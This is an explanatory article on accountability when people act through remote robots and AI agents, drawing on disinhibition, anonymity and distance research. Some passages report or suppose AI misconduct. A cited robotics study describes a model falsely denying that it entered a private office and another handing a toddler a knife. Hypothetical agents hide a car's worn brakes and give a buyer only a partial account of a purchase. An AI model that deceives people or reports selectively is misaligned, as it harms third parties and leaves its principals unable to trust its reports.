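# Accountability when people act through remotely operated machines and AI agents

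## What it means to act through a proxy

A proxy is a machine or AI agent through which a person acts in a place where they are not present. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses the steps itself. A hobbyist who films a park with a drone acts through a proxy, and so does a traveller who tells an AI agent to argue with an airline about a refund. People have long acted at a distance, by letter or through a hired hand. Newer machines also give them physical reach, so someone in one city can now pick up a glass in a kitchen in another. Researchers disagree about whether people behave worse when they act through a proxy, and lawyers are still working out who is accountable when somebody gets hurt.

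A person who acts through a proxy uses an interface, such as a joystick, a virtual-reality headset or a text box, to turn movements or words into commands. A machine or agent carries out the commands, and the result affects other people or their property. The person gets some information back, such as a camera picture or a line of text reading "task complete", but usually less than someone in the room would notice. The drone pilot sees the top of a stranger's head, and the traveller never sees the airline's employee at all. The people affected meet a machine or a message and often cannot tell who is behind it.

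More than one person or organisation may act through the same machine. The operator controls the machine from a distance, moment by moment. The principal is the person or organisation that instructs another person, a robot or an AI agent to act. Someone who flies a drone for fun is an operator with no principal. When a pilot flies one for a surveying firm, the pilot is the operator and the firm is the principal.

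### Teleoperation, remote assistance and delegation

Teleoperation is direct control of a distant machine through a live link. When a hobbyist pushes the stick left, the drone goes left. If the drone crashes, the hobbyist's steering caused it, barring a fault in the drone or the link.

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a machine or makes choices for it, but the machine otherwise controls itself. For example, a delivery robot comes to a fallen bicycle on the pavement, stops, and sends a picture to a worker, who selects "go round on the left". The robot's software then plans and drives the detour. The worker may spend only ten seconds helping and never see a pedestrian who steps out a moment later. Driverless taxis get similar help.

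People who delegate to an AI agent leave more to the software. Suppose someone asks an agent to sell an old car for at least 4,000 dollars, and the agent writes the advertisement, answers buyers and negotiates the price, but leaves out the worn brakes. The seller never typed a lie, and may never learn that a buyer asked about the brakes.

These arrangements overlap, partly because one person can run many machines. Shineha (2025), in *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars*, reviews a concept in which groups of people jointly operate numerous avatars and robots remotely, and lists accountability among the open issues. An operator with ten robots cannot steer all ten at once, so most of them must run on their own software most of the time, with the operator taking control from time to time.

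### One robot, several possible controllers

Households can already buy a robot that lets people drop in and out of control in this way. 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot, for $20,000 or rents it out for $499 a month, and its *NEO* product page promises early owners "basic autonomy". An owner can say "Get the door" and leave the steps to the robot, which is delegation. For work the robot has not learned, such as laundry, the owner can book a session in which an "Expert" from 1X "can remotely supervise its actions". The owner may also be able to take the controls, since the companion app includes teleoperation, according to Humanoid Guide's *1X NEO*.

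"Supervise" could mean that the Expert watches and picks among options, or that the Expert moves the robot's arms. Most reporting suggests the latter. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes a first wave of robots partly under teleoperation, and in October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO as already on sale and working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. However, 1X announced in a press release that NEO can now generate and execute actions by itself in a very wide range of situations. OODA Loop reported in *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* that 1X planned deliveries by December 2026 without specifying which functions would work unaided at launch, so nobody outside the company can say how much NEO does by itself.

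A guest in a house with such a robot might see it tidy the shelves at two o'clock on the owner's spoken instruction. At three, a 1X worker takes over to do the laundry. At four, the owner looks in from the office through the app. The robot's shape stays the same throughout, so the guest can't tell from it whether a stranger is watching through the cameras.

Most humanoid robots today are remotely operated, but many people wrongly believe they are autonomous, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026). Manufacturers do little to correct this belief. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner checked how ten of the manufacturers' promotional videos were labelled, either on the video or on the maker's page. Three carried a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label, and five had no statement either way. None told viewers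 when a person was steering. The sample is small, and Token Runner could not check the tenth video, from 1X.

### How far AI can run a body by itself

How much of the work falls to human operators depends on what software can do with a robot body, which in late 2026 varies greatly from task to task. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

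OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. In the laundry task, a chore 1X uses to advertise its human Experts, no model finished with any items in the washing machine.

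Factories are tidier than homes. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. Apollo 2 humanoids running the model sorted loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One model tracked the workflow while another moved the hands and arms, EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The project is a proof of concept on one repetitive job, and a 4% failure rate would be high for a robot handling dishes in someone's home.

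Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. Relative capability on this index rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before that. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

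An agent that can move a body skillfully may still behave badly in it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. They do mean that a principal who has only chatted with an agent knows rather little about what it will do when it controls a body.

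The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, published on an MIT website, raises the possibility that AI agents could soon use any physical robot or internet-connected device. It also points to doubts about reliability where safety is at stake, and to long delays between an agent's commands. So for now, people will both steer machines and instruct them, often with the same machine on the same day.

### What normally holds people back

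Restraint means holding back from harming or cheating others when one could gain by it. Face to face, several things produce it at once. It is hard to watch the person one has harmed, as a thief must when an old man searches his pockets in front of him. People also fear being identified and punished. And they want to keep thinking of themselves as decent, which can stop a theft that no one would ever discover.

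A proxy can interfere with each of these. A narrow camera picture or a text summary may leave the victim out. A machine with no name on it may hide the operator, and this kind of anonymity is one suspected cause of online disinhibition, the tendency to do things online that one would not do in person. Self-image is harder to escape, but people can switch off self-reproach, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. For example, they may shift the blame ("the robot dropped it") or use a euphemism ("the session had an incident"). A proxy may also weaken the sense of agency, the feeling that one has caused an action and its effects. A person who only clicked "go round on the left" may not feel that they caused a collision.

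All of this fits into one inequality. A person offends if

**G > p × F + M**

where G is the gain from the act, p the probability of being caught, F the penalty if caught, and M the moral cost, meaning everything unpleasant about doing the act that has nothing to do with getting caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 by weighing the gain against the chance and size of punishment; later economists added the moral cost. The sight of the victim and the wish to stay decent both belong in M. Fear of punishment is p × F.

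In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a worker tidying a stranger's home finds a private letter on the desk and could sell a photograph of it for 300 dollars. Getting caught would cost the worker 2,000 dollars in fines and lost wages. In one version, the worker is a cleaner who is physically in the room and whom the householder knows by name. In the other, the worker steers a humanoid robot from another city and has never met the householder.

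| Situation | p | p × F | M | Total cost | Offends for a gain of 300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 20% | 400 | 250 | 650 | No |
| By proxy | 5% | 100 | 80 | 180 | Yes |
| Only the chance of being caught falls | 5% | 100 | 250 | 350 | No |
| Only the moral cost falls | 20% | 400 | 80 | 480 | No |
| By proxy, with every session recorded under the worker's name | 60% | 1,200 | 80 | 1,280 | No |

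With these numbers, the worker goes ahead only if both changes happen together. The last row matters more for policy. A machine can record everything its operator sees and does, so acting by proxy may make workers far more likely to be caught than they would be in the room. Even a smaller increase could be enough, because with a moral cost of 80, the worker holds back once p reaches (300 − 80) / 2,000, or 11%. An employer could reach that level with recordings and spot checks, without raising the moral cost. The worker has to know about the checks, though, because people are deterred only by how likely they think they are to be caught.

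The inequality is crude in two ways. It assumes that a large enough gain will always outweigh conscience, but plenty of people would not sell the letter for any sum. It also assumes that somebody decides to commit the act. The car seller above decided only to give a loose instruction and not to ask questions afterwards, and that decision may weigh much less on his conscience than telling a buyer to his face that the brakes are fine. Experiments and field evidence are needed to establish whether real proxies lower p and M, and by how much.

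### Accountability, attribution and liability

Hill Dickinson asks "who is responsible if a robot causes harm" and offers the manufacturer, the operator and the software provider as candidates. "Responsible" has several meanings here. Attribution is tracing a harmful act to a particular person's conduct or decision. Accountability is being identifiable, having to answer for an act, and facing consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm, or exposure to punishment for it.

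Attribution can easily exist without liability or accountability. Imagine that a home humanoid drops a pan of hot water on a visitor's foot while a remote worker is controlling it. The company's records prove that the worker opened the robot's hand, so attribution is complete. But the worker took reasonable care and the video had frozen, so under a law that requires fault, nobody owes the visitor anything. Nor is the worker held accountable, because the company keeps the worker's name to itself and asks for no explanation.

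In a variation of this case, the records are gone, and no one can establish whether the worker or the software opened the hand. But the company's contract promises to pay for any injury its robots cause, and an insurer sends the visitor a cheque. Liability was settled even though attribution failed, and no one had to explain anything.

Suppose instead that the records are gone, the contract contains no such promise, and the visitor has no legal claim. The head of the remote-operations team still goes to see the visitor, explains how the team ran its sessions that day, and loses a year's bonus over it. The team head has been held accountable, even though nobody is liable and the cause is still unknown.

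## How anonymity and invisibility loosen restraint online

Psychologists' research on rudeness in chat rooms long predates rentable humanoid robots, but it is still the main evidence on how people behave when nobody can see or name them. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (2004), the psychologist John Suler proposed six features of online communication that loosen restraint, usually in combination.

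### Suler's six factors

A man dislikes the new café on his street. He would complain at the counter only that his coffee was cold, but at home he writes a post calling the owner a thief.

A man who posts under an invented name fears less for his reputation because people who meet him offline can't connect him with the post. He may even tell himself that the person who wrote it wasn't really him. Suler calls this separation of an act from the rest of a person's life dissociative anonymity.

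He also doesn't see the owner's face fall, and the owner doesn't see him sneer. Even when two people know who the other is, invisibility can remove the frowns, sighs and shaken heads that would hold them back in a face-to-face conversation.

Asynchronicity, the gap between a message and its answer, removes the immediate reaction. The owner may not read the post until the next day. Suler uses the online therapist Kali Munro's phrase "emotional hit and run" to describe posting something hostile and leaving.

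When the owner does reply, the man reads the words in a voice he has imagined, perhaps a whining one. Suler calls this solipsistic introjection. The other person becomes partly a character in the reader's head, because the reader has no real voice or manner to correct the impression.

The man may also feel that online quarrels are a kind of game that ends when he closes his laptop. This is called dissociative imagination, and it removes his sense that what he does online is part of real life and subject to its rules.

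The last factor is the minimisation of status and authority. Online text leaves out the clothes, bearing and surroundings that convey rank, so if the café owner is also a magistrate, nothing on the screen shows it. People who don't notice rank worry less about disapproval and punishment.

In the inequality G > p × F + M, anonymity mainly lowers p, the chance of being caught. The other factors mostly lower M, moral restraint, although someone who forgets about authority may also underestimate F, the penalty.

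The same loosening of restraint can also do good. Suler distinguishes toxic disinhibition, such as insults and threats, from benign disinhibition, in which people admit fears they have hidden from everyone or go out of their way to help strangers. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a person tells a new correspondent many secrets and regrets it the next morning.

Suler argues that people's behavior online is no truer to who they are than their behavior offline. When a man is polite in a café and vicious online, his politeness is as much a part of him as his anger. If Suler is right, changing the setting can change how people behave without reforming their character.

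Suler based the list on observation and clinical theory and did not measure how much each factor contributes. On a typical message board, several factors occur together, so separating their effects takes an experiment.

### Eye contact and hostility

Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, separated three of the possible causes. They recruited 142 students in Israel, half of them women, paired them at random, put partners in separate rooms, and asked each pair to settle a dilemma by typed chat. They varied whether partners gave each other identifying details, whether a webcam showed a side view of the partner's body, and whether close-up cameras let partners make eye contact. In one of the eight resulting combinations, partners knew nothing about each other and saw only each other's eyes.

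The researchers then measured flaming, meaning hostile language such as insults, swearing and threats. They used participants' own reports, expert judges' ratings and text analysis.

Eye contact was the only factor with a significant effect of its own (p < 0.01, a result chance alone would rarely produce), although the researchers had expected anonymity to matter most. Anonymity made a difference only in combination with eye contact, and seeing the partner's body made no significant difference. Scientific American reported that participants were twice as likely to be hostile when they could not see each other's eyes, and that even anonymous pairs who saw only each other's eyes rarely made threats.

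The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems against anonymity as a cause of hostility. A name restrains people mostly because somebody could use it against them later, but the participants were strangers in a laboratory, and the researchers collected their chats in every condition. Everyone also typed, so the experiment shows what makes chat more or less hostile but doesn't compare chat with meeting in person. Near-constant eye contact is also unusual, and some participants may have been polite because they felt watched.

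A follow-up study, *The benign online disinhibition effect* (Lapidot-Lefler and Barak, 2015), tested whether the same three factors led to positive forms of disinhibition in 144 new participants. Pairs first chose which of nine fictional patients should get a kidney. Then they imagined that they both needed the kidney, and each tried to persuade the other to give it up. The "identified" participants received fictional names, addresses and jobs, which makes this study an even weaker test of anonymity than the first.

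None of the three factors had a significant overall effect on either self-disclosure or helpfulness. On single measures, which the researchers advised treating with caution, people without eye contact revealed slightly more about themselves, scoring 58.6 on a combined scale against 52.6 for those with it. Eye contact accounted for about 3% of the variation in those scores. The combined helpfulness scores were practically identical, at 10.1 without eye contact and 10.2 with it, although the lack of eye contact had made strangers nastier in the other experiment.

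An ordinary video call does not restore eye contact. As Lapidot-Lefler and Barak point out, a caller can look at the camera or at the other person's face on the screen, but not both. A robot with a screen for a face would have the same problem unless its makers positioned the camera to allow eye contact.

### Sharing money with a blurred face

Writing hostile words costs no money. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a person's face also changes how much money others give them. In their dictator game, a participant received 2 dollars and decided how much to give to a partner, who had no say. The partner's face appeared either clearly or as a coarse grid of coloured squares. Each participant played several rounds with different partners, and the researchers paid out one round in real money.

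In a second game, participants split 2 dollars between the partner and the World Food Programme, keeping nothing for themselves. If blurring makes people care less about the partner, the charity should get more.

| Experiment | People recruited | What participants saw | Gift to a blurred partner, compared with a clear one | Gift to the charity when the partner was blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 | Photographs, either all clear or all blurred | 14 cents less | No significant difference |
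| 2 | 211 | Photographs, some clear and some blurred | 29 cents less | 20 cents more |
| 3 | 200 | 30-second video calls, some clear and some blurred | 17 cents less | 23 cents less |

In all three experiments, participants gave less to partners whose photographs were blurred. Partners could not punish a mean split with or without the blur, so the blur must have made giving less feel less wrong rather than reduced the fear of being caught. The effect was modest, at 7% to 15% of the money available. It was largest in the second experiment, where participants saw clear and blurred photographs in turn and could more easily guess what the researchers were testing.

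In the video calls, people favoured the blurred partner over the charity, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and Köbis and colleagues admit they have no convincing explanation. The calls ran without sound, as one of the researchers said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *New Technologies Have the Potential to Permanently Change the Fabric of Society*. Hearing the partner's voice might have made up for some of what the blur removed.

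Evidence on dissociative imagination is thinner. Macdonald (2020), in *Avatars, Disconnecting Agents*, asked 96 American students to imagine they had just watched a bad singer on YouTube and to write a comment giving their honest opinion. Of those who were to post under their own name and photograph, 6% wrote something negative, compared with 22% of those given the username "YoutubeAccount-99" and a blank picture, and 69% of those given "SuperMeanCritic-99" and a cartoon of a mean face. A made-up character therefore had a much larger effect than a missing name. But the scenario was imaginary, and students given the name SuperMeanCritic could reasonably have taken it as a request to act the part.

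### Group norms as a rival explanation

According to an older theory, deindividuation, people in an anonymous crowd lose self-awareness and stop following social norms. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's 2012 paper recounts a 1969 experiment in which Philip Zimbardo asked participants to give electric shocks to others. Participants in hoods and loose smocks gave longer shocks than those wearing their own clothes and name tags.

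The social identity account of norms is nearly the opposite. According to Cho and Kim's summary in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, anonymity strengthens whichever group identity is most prominent in people's minds, along with the behaviour that the group expects. When people can't see one another as individuals, they think of themselves more as group members and act accordingly. Anonymity should therefore make a forum for bereaved parents gentler and a forum for feuding football fans worse. A supporter of this account could say that Zimbardo's hoods didn't free anyone from norms, because a hood itself suggests a norm of threatening behaviour. SuperMeanCritic also fits the account.

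The social identity account can also explain results that don't fit Suler's account well. The 2012 paper cites a study by Douglas and McGarty in which people whose names or addresses were disclosed flamed more than anonymous people. Someone who wants to impress their own side has a reason to be rude under their own name. However, Finn notes in *Negatively Disinhibited Online Communication* (2016) that hostility is routine on sites where users can see each other, and argues that neither kind of theory about visual anonymity fully explains it.

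If the account is right, what a company's robot operators say to each other about the householders they work for may matter as much as whether the householders know the operators' names.

### Hostile people or hostile places

The internet may change very few people. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested what they call the mismatch hypothesis, that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation and goes wrong in impersonal online discussion. They considered three ways this could make online politics more hostile. People might behave worse online than offline, unpleasant people might be more likely to join online discussions, or people might misjudge how hostile the discussions are.

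Eight studies with 8,434 participants, combining surveys in several countries with behavioural experiments, found only limited signs that online discussion attracts a more hostile crowd. Most of the hostility came from people who crave status, are drawn to politics, and are equally hostile online and offline. These people are more visible online, where thousands of strangers can read a rant that only their family would hear at dinner, and this partly explains why online discussions feel worse.

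Later work also suggests that wider society matters. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found more online hostility in less democratic and less economically equal countries. The platforms are much the same across countries, so their design can't explain all of the difference. The data are observational, so they do not establish that inequality causes the hostility.

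Bor and Petersen's findings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Suler's theory, at least for political argument. They fit better with the laboratory experiments, which tested narrower things. Köbis and colleagues gave people a tempting choice and hid the one person who would lose by it. People who argue about politics seldom gain money from it, and many want to be noticed, so hiding might defeat their purpose. A remote worker who comes across a private letter is more like a player in the dictator game.

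Waytz and Gray (2018) reviewed research on whether online technology makes people less sociable and found the evidence inconclusive. In data from about 60 countries, people reported less empathy where more of the population was online, but the link was no longer significant once they accounted for how individualistic each country was. They concluded that the effect depends mostly on whether a technology helps people understand other people's thoughts and feelings or hides them.

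### South Korea's real-name law

If anonymity loosens restraint, removing it should restore some. South Korea tried this nationally from July 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The law covered 37 sites at first and 153 from 2009. Online libel was punishable by up to three years in prison.

The law did not require sites to display anyone's real name, and most let users keep their pseudonyms. Posters stayed anonymous to their readers, but the site and the authorities could now trace them. In the inequality, the law raised p and left the moral cost roughly unchanged.

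Cho and Kim counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two political forums, one where users posted under pseudonyms and one that already displayed real names. They compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after, and made the same comparison for the summer of 2006, when there was no such law.

| Forum | Posts with swearing, summer 2006 (no law) | Posts with swearing, summer 2007 (before and after the law) |
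|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | 5.95%, then 6.68% | 5.16%, then 3.71% |
| Real names | 6.88%, then 5.17% | 4.66%, then 4.71% |

Swearing fell by more than a quarter on the pseudonym forum and didn't change on the real-name forum, as one would expect if traceability restrains people. But Cho and Kim also followed individual users. Of the 199 people on the pseudonym forum who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it. In 2006, without a law, the figure was 30%. The law evidently didn't stop people who were already swearing, so the fall must have had another cause, such as different people posting or the same people swearing less often.

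The law may also have changed what users believed more than what the authorities could do. Most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up, so existing members did not have to do anything new.

South Korea's communications regulator gave an even lower estimate, finding that the policy had reduced malicious comments by 0.9%, as Poynter (2012) reported.

The law also required sites to collect identity data, which attracted thieves. According to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million South Koreans from one company, and the real-name rule made the breach worse. On 23 August 2012, the eight judges of the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. They held that it undermined free speech because people who feared punishment would not voice dissent, according to Lee (2012),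 *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. In 2018 the court reaffirmed that the constitution protects anonymous comments, according to the Korea Economic Institute.

Naver, the country's leading web portal, later tried a milder measure and made each user's past comments public. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* found that malicious comments fell, but so did every other kind.

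The court's reasoning applies less strongly to robots. Someone steering a machine through a stranger's kitchen is not expressing dissent, so requiring operators to be traceable would suppress very little speech. Data breaches would still be a danger, since any register of operators is worth stealing.

### The six factors applied to robots and AI agents

A remote worker steering a home robot is anonymous to the people in the room, though not to an employer that records the sessions. Korean posters were in roughly the same position after 2007, unnamed in public but traceable by a company. A person who instructs an AI agent often has to give up anonymity to get the task done. For example, an airline can't refund a ticket without knowing whose it is. But when an agent writes reviews under an invented name, the person instructing it is well hidden unless the agent carries an identifier that leads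 back to them.

Robot operators can see the people around the robot, sometimes from very close, but those people can't see them. A guest may look straight into the robot's cameras and show the operator her eyes without seeing his. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak gave eye contact to both partners or to neither, so their results don't show what happens when only one partner can see the other's eyes. The dictator games suggest that a clear view of the other person's face preserves some restraint, which is a reason to give operators a sharp picture even when they could steer with a poor one. When someone instructs an AI agent instead, neither side sees the other.

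Asynchronicity hardly applies to teleoperation. If the robot knocks a glass out of a guest's hand, the operator hears the shout almost at once. In remote assistance, the worker may have moved on to another robot before anyone complains. With an AI agent, the reaction may never reach the user. An agent haggling over a used sofa could read the seller's message that she needs the money for rent, offer less anyway, and tell the user only that it bought the sofa for 40 dollars.

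Solipsistic introjection depends on text, so it should be weak in an operator who hears real voices. It may not apply to the sofa buyer either, because he has no picture of the seller at all.

Dissociative imagination seems more likely in the robot's operator than in the sofa buyer. A headset and hand controllers resemble gaming equipment, and the robot's body is not the operator's own, so a shift in someone's kitchen could start to feel like a game. Macdonald's experiment only weakly supports this. The sofa buyer usually has no character to play, because he wants a real sofa for his own living room.

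Authority weakens, though unevenly, when people act through remotely operated machines or AI agents. A police officer can order a robot to stop but can't take hold of a person steering it from another country, though the operator's employer may be watching the same camera feed. A private person who instructs an agent at home has no supervisor, and the agent may reduce a lawyer's stern letter to one line in a summary.

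All six factors concern people who commit the act themselves, even if they only type it. The sofa buyer, like the car seller with the worn brakes, only gave an instruction. Giving an instruction instead of acting himself could loosen his restraint even if the woman selling the sofa knew his name and face.

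## Killing and harming at a distance

The dictator games with blurred faces involved only small sums of money. Military writers have long made a similar claim about killing, that it gets easier as the victim gets further away. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, gave the claim its best-known form in *On Killing* (1995). He arranged ways of killing on a scale from bombing and artillery to knives and bare hands, and argued that soldiers become more reluctant as the victim gets closer. He wrote that he had found nobody who refused to kill at the longest ranges.

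Part of Grossman's evidence is weak. He relied on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who reported that only 15% to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. The historian Roger Spiller searched Marshall's papers in the 1980s and found no sign that Marshall had collected such figures. Distance may explain little of artillerymen's readiness to fire, because they work in crews, under orders, and usually in less danger than a man with a bayonet.

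Armed drones revived the argument. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that crews who fight through screens, thousands of miles from the battlefield, might develop a "PlayStation mentality" towards killing.

Alston's warning combines physical distance with what the operator sees and hears, but one doesn't determine the other. A gunner who shells a village from 15 kilometres away never sees it. The crew of a Reaper, a large armed drone, may sit in Nevada, some 12,000 kilometres from an Afghan farmer, and know what time he feeds his goats. Grossman partly allowed for this by treating killing through a screen or a thermal sight as a separate, "mechanical" kind of distance. He also thought that contempt for the enemy's culture or morals could create distance.

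Physical distance alone may make no difference to whether people feel obliged to help. Nagel and Waldmann's *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* points out that a stranger nearby usually differs from one far away in other ways too. People learn of the nearby stranger's trouble more directly, are more likely to belong to the same group as him, and can do more about it. In five experiments that separated these factors, distance itself did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help. Harming could still work differently.

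### Milgram's shocks, from the next room and by hand

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s are the classic test of closeness to a victim. Local men took part in what they thought was a memory study. Each read word pairs to a "learner" and, after every wrong answer, pressed a switch to give him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising with each error up to 450. The learner was acting and received no shocks. When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to go on.

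*Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes four variations in which Milgram brought the learner closer step by step. Forty men took part in each.

| Where the learner was | What the participant perceived | Went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| In another room | Pounding on the wall at 300 volts, then silence | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room | Shouts and complaints through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
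| In the same room, about half a metre away | The learner in full view | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with his hand on a metal plate | The learner's hand, which the participant had to force onto the plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Shouts through the wall stopped hardly any more participants than pounding did. Some sign of suffering seemed to matter, because nearly every participant went to the end in pilot runs where the learner made no sound. The share who went to the end dropped sharply when the learner was in view. With so few men in each group, the gap between 40% and 30% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 65% and 30% is very unlikely to be.

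No learner in Milgram's experiments sat further away than the next room, so the results don't show how people behave over long distances. They also don't isolate the effect of seeing the victim, because a learner in the same room could see the participant too. Milgram suggested that people may find it harder to hurt someone who is watching them do it, which fits Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's later finding about eye contact. A drone operator sees the victim, who can see the drone but not the operator.

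In another variation, the participant did the paperwork while a second man, also an actor, pressed the switch. Thirty-seven of 40 participants stayed to the end. This result is also relevant to people who act through intermediaries.

Distance from the experimenter, by contrast, reduced obedience. When he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when he was present. Some told him they were raising the voltage but kept giving the weakest shock. A drone operator's commander may also be far away but can often watch the same video, which makes it harder to disobey secretly.

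Critics have doubted since the 1960s that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), analysed an unpublished study by one of Milgram's assistants. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts.

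Doubt about whether the shocks were real is a particular problem for the proximity results. A man who hears thumps from next door can more easily tell himself that it is all staged than a man who is holding the learner's wrist. Part of the fall from 65% to 30% may therefore come from stronger belief in the shocks rather than greater reluctance to hurt someone the participant could see.

Perry also found from the archived recordings that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed some participants much harder than others. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher question whether "obedience" is the right word, since many participants seem to have carried on because they believed in the scientific project. In 2014, Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 of the variations, with 740 participants, and closeness to the learner was still among the factors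 that predicted who would stop. However, pooling the data can't correct for participants who doubted that the shocks were real.

### Ladybugs on a video link

Nobody could ethically repeat Milgram's experiment with a real victim, and a pretend human victim can make participants suspicious. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues instead used ladybugs, which many people find cute or lucky and would rather not kill. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes their method.

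The researchers told 317 undergraduates that they were studying a machine for killing insects. The machine was a black box with a conveyor belt on top. Each student watched an assistant demonstrate how ladybugs dropped into the box, which appeared to grind them up at once. The student then received ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules, with instructions to kill at least two to test the machine properly, and as many of the rest as they liked. The machine was fake and harmed no ladybugs.

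One group sat two feet from the machine. The others sat in a different room and saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of these remote students that the machine was elsewhere in the building, and the other half that it was in a laboratory on the far side of the country.

Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than students connected to it by video link. Among the remote students, those who believed the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was down the corridor. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

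In some ways the ladybug experiment is better evidence than Milgram's. The students could stop after two ladybugs without defying anyone, and they faced no penalty for killing all ten. The chance of being caught, p, and the penalty, F, were therefore irrelevant in the inequality G > p × F + M. The video link must have changed the students' moral reluctance, M, unless it changed what they believed. They may have been less sure that the ladybugs on the screen were real or were dying, just as Milgram's participants may have had more doubts about a man in another room. The comparison between the two remote groups involved only part of the sample, so it could have missed a small effect of distance.

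The remote students had live pictures and sound, yet they killed more ladybugs than the students who were there. A good camera may therefore not restrain people as much as being present does. A clear picture of a person might restrain them more than one of a ladybug, which cannot plead and has no face for a better camera to show.

### Felt distance in imagined dilemmas

Experiments on killing usually have to use imaginary victims. In *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) used interactive videos based on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway train is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Participants saw each scene from a first-person view and chose whether to sacrifice one person or let five die.

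In the first study, 261 participants faced dilemmas in which they would push the victim, shoot him, or pull a lever that opened a trapdoor under him. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that they were less willing to sacrifice him when the method brought them closer. But pushing also takes physical force and direct contact, so it differs from pulling a lever in more than distance. A second study, with 46 new participants, used a lever every time and changed only the visible distance.

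Kara-Yakoubian reports that greater distance made people more willing to sacrifice the victim in the second study too. In their own summary, Alfeo and colleagues conclude more cautiously that large differences in perceived distance influence moral choices, while minor ones don't meaningfully affect them. The cautious reading is better because there were 46 participants and their choices had no real consequences.

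Participants felt guilt, shame and regret most strongly when the victim was close. They also rated their feelings about the option they had rejected as more intense than their feelings about the one they had chosen, which suggests that they picked the option they expected to feel less bad about. Distance might therefore reduce restraint by reducing the guilt people expect to feel.

However, someone who pulls the lever to sacrifice one person and save five gains nothing and may be following their conscience. The dilemmas are closer to the position of an officer weighing a strike against the lives it might save than to that of a worker tempted to sell a stranger's letter.

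### Drone crews

Reaper crews kill people from further away than almost anyone in history. Peter Lee, who studies military ethics at the University of Portsmouth, drew on 90 interviews with crew members and their families for his work on Britain's Reaper force. He describes a "distance paradox" in which these crews are physically further from their targets than any others in the Royal Air Force, yet may be emotionally closer to them than a fast-jet pilot is.

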